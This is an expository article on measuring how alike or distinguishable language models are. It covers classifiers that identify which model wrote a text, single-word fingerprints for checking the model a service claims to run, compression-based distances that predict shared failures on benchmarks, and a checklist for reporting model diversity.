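Two studies can reach opposite conclusions and both be right. For example, two models might always give the same advice about stale bread, to freeze it, in the same words, except that the second always adds a bold heading. The models' ideas are identical, but anyone who knows about the heading can always tell which model wrote an answer.

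The total variation distance makes this exact. If two models are equally likely to have written a text, the best possible accuracy in naming the author is

best accuracy = (1 + total variation distance) / 2

For the full texts, the distance is 1 and the best accuracy is 100%. For the ideas alone, the distance is 0 and the best accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. If the first model used the heading in 10% of its answers and the second in 90%, the distance would be 0.8 and the best accuracy 90%.

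Small differences also add up over a long text. Suppose one model shows a certain habit in 60% of its texts and the other in 40%. Guessing from that habit alone would identify the right model 60% of the time. With 101 independent habits of this kind, choosing the model that most of them suggest would be right about 98% of the time, even though the models overlap heavily on each habit.

Accuracy therefore shows whether a consistent difference exists, but not how large or important it is. Accuracy would also be 100% if the two models recommended different things, so the score can't distinguish that difference from the bold heading.

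### What the classifier uses

Sun and colleagues altered the answers in several ways and trained new classifiers on the altered answers. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full answer | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Punctuation removed and words in random order | 88.9% |
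| Formatting only, with the words replaced by a placeholder | 73.1% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |
| Punctuation removed and letters in random order | 39.1% |

No single feature accounts for the result. Formatting alone was enough to identify which model wrote most answers, but removing it barely lowered the accuracy. Word choice was also a strong clue. For example, ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". The first token of an answer alone gave about 50% accuracy.

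The summaries come closest to a test of content, because they drop most of the phrasing and layout. The 58.1% result for summaries suggests that the assistants also differ in what they include. But a summary may keep some of the original wording, so content may not explain the whole result.

*Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) seems to contradict the result for paraphrases. Its classifier used word frequencies to identify which of seven models had written a passage. Accuracy was 98.7% on the original passages and 96.7% after translation into another language and back, but only 53.1% after paraphrasing and 29.0% after a change of style. A second classifier's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 9.4% after the change of style, below the 14.3% expected from guessing.

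A result below chance suggests that this classifier was trained on the original passages and that the new style made it pick the wrong models. If so, the later study tested whether an existing classifier keeps working after someone rewrites the text, whereas Sun and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained on paraphrases can still find a difference. The rewriting methods may also have changed the text to different degrees.

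Recent models can often identify the source of a text without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, had 34 models from 11 labs write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then asked other models who had written each text, without giving a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the correct lab for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but accuracy for the other eight labs was at most 35%. The judges usually mistook Kimi K3 for Claude, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT.

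Desai and colleagues suggest that some labs may have trained their models on other labs' outputs. Sun and colleagues show that such training can make models harder to tell apart. After they trained Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy in distinguishing the two fell from 96.5% to 59.8% (chance is 50%). But the judges may also be less familiar with the smaller labs' styles, so their mistakes are only weak evidence that those labs' models are alike.

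### Identifying a model from single words

A one-word answer leaves almost no room for style, but models can still be identifiable by the words they choose. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) tested 165 models on ten tasks, such as naming a random number or a favourite colour, each in four languages. Most models answered each of the 40 prompts 30 times. Asked for a random number from 1 to 100 in English, Qwen3-Max always answered 42, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

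A model's fingerprint is its set of answer distributions for the 40 prompts. Bruckner compared fingerprints using Jensen–Shannon divergence. For a single prompt, the median divergence was 0.075 bits between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.489 bits between different models.

The test's main use is to check whether a company that sells access to a model is really running that model. It accepts the claim if the two fingerprints are close enough. At the threshold where both error rates are equal, it rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of wrong ones. At that rate, about 12 of the 164 other models would pass as any given model, so the test is better at checking a claimed identity than at picking one model out of 165. The full test compares up to 600 answers, so one token is enough only in the sense that each answer is one word long.

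For models with relatives in the study, the closest fingerprint belonged to the same family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. The One-Word Census matched models to relatives about as often, but its null model predicted 46%, so its result is much weaker evidence of family resemblance.

Some differences between fingerprints may come from the companies that run the models. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of services that claimed to run the same model, and ten pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. The study also left out models that always reason before answering.

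These fingerprints are compatible with the agreement in the census. Even if nearly all models answer "oak" when asked for a tree, they can differ in which number they pick most often, and a few prompts that ask for a number are enough to tell them apart.

*Machine individuality* (2026) measured agreement and individuality in the same data, by having ten models rate words on 14 scales. It treats each rating as a sum of four parts:

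rating = shared view of the word + model's general tendency + model's own view of the word + noise

Separating the last two parts requires repeated ratings. The pattern the models shared was the largest part, at 32.1% of the variance, but the models also differed from one another in stable ways. The best predictor of a model's difference from the others on one scale was its difference from them on the other scales.

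### Does one measure predict another?

The evidence so far suggests that easy measures are poor substitutes for difficult ones. Questionnaire scores barely matched the replies models were likely to write, and cosine similarity only modestly predicted whether two answers shared an idea.

Tieman and co-author Evan Markou tested whether a score based on models' ordinary writing predicts which models fail together. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to the 100 requests used in *Artificial Hivemind*. Their score starts from the normalised compression distance (NCD):

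NCD = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Here C is the size of a text after compression, and xy is the two texts joined together. If two texts compress to 400 bytes each and to 600 bytes together, the distance is 200/400 = 0.5. Identical texts score close to 0, and texts with no shared patterns score close to 1.

This distance also depends on which characters the texts contain, so the researchers scrambled the characters of every answer and measured the distances again. For each request, they used the scrambled distances to predict the original ones across all 703 pairs of models, and kept what the prediction didn't explain. They call this remainder, which reflects how the text is ordered, inferred generative-process diversity, but acknowledge that it can't reconstruct a model's internal computation.

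The same models then answered questions from ten benchmarks five times each. For every pair of models, the researchers counted how often both gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong. They corrected this rate for chance with a formula like kappa, then averaged the rank correlations over the benchmarks. A negative correlation means pairs that differed more shared fewer failures.

| Distance between models' writing | Controlling for capability | Also controlling for the other distance |
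|---|---|---|
| Compression, after the correction | −0.148 | −0.216 |
| Embedding | −0.019 | +0.160 |

The correlation of −0.216 has a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. The estimate was negative on all ten benchmarks, although the interval included zero on six. The effect is small, accounting for about 5% of the remaining variance in ranks. Still, the average corrected rate of shared wrong answers was 0.167 for the pairs closest in compression distance and 0.086 for the furthest. For the pairs closest and furthest in embedding distance, the rates were 0.141 and 0.139.

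There are several reasons for caution:

- The two distances are hard to separate, because their rank correlation is 0.789. The positive figure for embeddings describes only the part that compression doesn't explain, so it doesn't mean that differences in meaning cause shared failures.
- The correction reverses the result. The uncorrected compression distance had a correlation of +0.101 with shared failure.
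- The method of controlling for capability matters. Without embedding distance as a control, the estimate was −0.143 when the researchers used ranks and −0.026 when they used a simple linear adjustment.
- The embedding distance came from one small model, MiniLM, and a better embedding might predict more.
- The main analysis didn't control for shared developers. Related models may write alike and fail alike, which would produce some of the correlation.

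The chance correction accounts for tempting wrong answers but not for differences in question difficulty, so models may share some failures because those questions are hard.

The study also shows why a strong correlation between two scores doesn't make them interchangeable. If two scores correlate at 0.79 and the first correlates at −0.2 with some outcome, the second's correlation with that outcome could be anywhere from −0.76 to +0.44.

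### Validating a score against an outcome

A diversity score is useful for choosing models if choosing by it leads to better results. Suppose a company's main model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions, and the company wants a second model to check its answers.

| Candidate | Total errors | Errors shared with the main model | Main model's errors it could catch | Errors where the main model is right |
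|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 80 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| C | 120 | 30 | 70 | 90 |

Candidate C could catch more of the main model's mistakes even though it makes more mistakes itself. It would also raise more false alarms, so the better choice depends on whether missed mistakes or false alarms do more harm. A valid diversity score would show that C is the more independent model before anyone had the answer key.

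To test this, researchers would choose the outcome first, then calculate the score from one set of prompts and use it to pick pairs of models. They would then count how many mistakes each pair catches on new questions. The score should do better than simple rules, such as picking the two most accurate models or two models from different companies. It should also work for models that weren't used to develop it.

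Tieman and Markou did part of this test, because the writing and the benchmark answers came from separate tasks. They didn't test whether picking models by their score improves a system's results.

A measure validated for one purpose still has to be validated for another. A score that registers bold headings would help to trace a text's source, but it wouldn't help someone who wants story ideas. For that use, the measure could be validated against how many of ten suggestions a reader finds both new and useful.

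### What a report of model diversity should state

- What the score measures, and when two answers count as the same.
- Whether the figure is within-model, between-model or pooled, and how much weight each model has.
- The null model, and any human baseline calculated with the same formula.
- How the researchers chose the prompts, and whether they did so before seeing the answers.
- The exact models, with their developers, training stages and the companies that ran them.
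- The temperature, top-p, system prompt, reasoning setting and length limit, with evidence that the temperature setting had an effect.
- The number of answers per prompt, and the treatment of refusals and failed answers.
- The margin of error, and whether it comes from resampling answers, prompts or models.
- The share of the most common answer and examples of the rare ones, alongside any average.
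- The practical outcome that the score predicts, if the report claims one.
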